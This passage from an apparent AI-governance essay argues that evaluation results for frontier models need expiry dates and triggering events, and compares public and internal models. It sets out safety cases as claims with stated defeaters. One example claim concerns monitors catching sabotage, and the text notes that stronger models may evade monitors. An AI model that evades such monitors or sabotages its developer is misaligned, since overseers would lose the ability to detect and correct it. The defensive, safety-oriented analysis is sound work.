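In Anthropic's August report, an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8% on the test of substituting for researchers, 8 points above Mythos Preview and 12.5 above Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release it. Mowshowitz points out that Model 2 could be too dangerous to release, but it could also be highly specialized for internal work, or Anthropic might not want to help others move faster. The decision to withhold it is therefore weak evidence that it had crossed a particular threshold.

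For dangers inside the company, the gap between public and internal models has the same effect as an older test result. If the best internal model is three months ahead of the public one, its effective compute is 1.7 times as high at the baseline rate and 3 times as high at the doubled rate. At the doubled rate, if testers found the public model to be 3-fold below a threshold, the internal model could already be at that threshold on the day of the test.

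Tests of the public model are still the right evidence about misuse by ordinary customers, who can't use the internal one, but they are much less useful for judging the risks of theft, sabotage or automated research inside the company. According to Mills, Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. Developers should therefore keep separate, dated results for their public models and their strongest internal ones. This matters most during a pause in public releases, because the gap between the two widens if internal development continues.

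### Safety cases that staff can update

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the context is part of the claim, a new group of users can make the argument out of date even if the model stays the same. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Its definition of development includes fine-tuning, so the explanation has to hold after each fine-tune.

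A developer can make a safety case easier to update by dividing it into claims and deciding beforehand what would undermine each one. An invented case for using a model inside a company might include these:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is at least 3-fold below the threshold for automated research | A confirmatory assessment of the March 1 snapshot | The calculated life runs out, or a new scaffold greatly raises the snapshot's scores |
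| Only trained staff can use the model | Access logs | The logs show another team using it |
| Monitors would catch an attempt at sabotage | Tests in which staff tell the model to avoid detection | The model evades the monitors in a new test |

If the company gives another team access, staff can revise the claim about users and check whether the overall conclusion still follows. They don't have to repeat the capability tests unless the new team will also use stronger tools.

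Several claims can fail together. A more capable model may be closer to the research threshold and also better at evading monitors, so the tests of the monitors can become outdated along with the capability result. After a large jump in capability, staff should review the whole argument even if only one piece of evidence has visibly changed.

Developers and evaluators have begun to include parts of this approach in their documents. In METR's example framework, a developer's report to regulators must describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for proceeding would no longer hold. Each updated report has a version number and a list of changes. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change the company's assessment.

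There is little experience yet of how well this works for frontier models. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. An old list of claims may therefore omit a danger that only a stronger model poses. Cotra argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is so young that it is hard to confidently limit how large the risk could be even a few months ahead. This is a good reason to have a safety case about loss of control expire soon, even if nothing has visibly changed.

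### Expiry dates and expiry events

A fixed expiry date is easy for outsiders to check, but like a calendar trigger, it can come too late if capability grows faster than expected. With no error allowance, a six-month expiry is right for a 3-fold distance if capability grows at the baseline rate, but three months too late if it grows at twice that rate. A fixed date can also force testers to repeat a study when nothing important has changed.

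A developer can instead list events that end a result's validity, such as a new tool or a serious incident. This ties expiry to real changes, but someone has to anticipate the event, notice it and admit that it matters. Companies have a commercial reason to decide that a change was too small to count. Gradual growth is especially easy to miss because it may not include any single notable event.

Developers should therefore set both an expiry date and a list of events that make a result expire, and treat the result as expired at whichever comes first. METR's example similarly combines regular updates with updates after material changes. It also includes a developer forecast of when its models will reach the next level of risk, with a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The 10th-percentile date is a better expiry date than the median, because there is an even chance that the model will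 have reached that level by the median date.

Suppose testers find that the March 1 snapshot is 3-fold below a threshold, and the developer plans for the doubled rate. With no error allowance, the result expires on June 1. If the developer lets customers fine-tune the model on May 4, the result expires that day unless the assessment allowed for fine-tuning. If growth is slower than expected, the developer can extend the date only after a new test comparing the current version with the March 1 snapshot.

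When a result expires, the developer should restrict the model or apply interim safeguards until it has a new result, because an expiry date makes little difference if the developer carries on as before. If the old result showed that the model was over a threshold, the safeguards should stay in place however old the result is.
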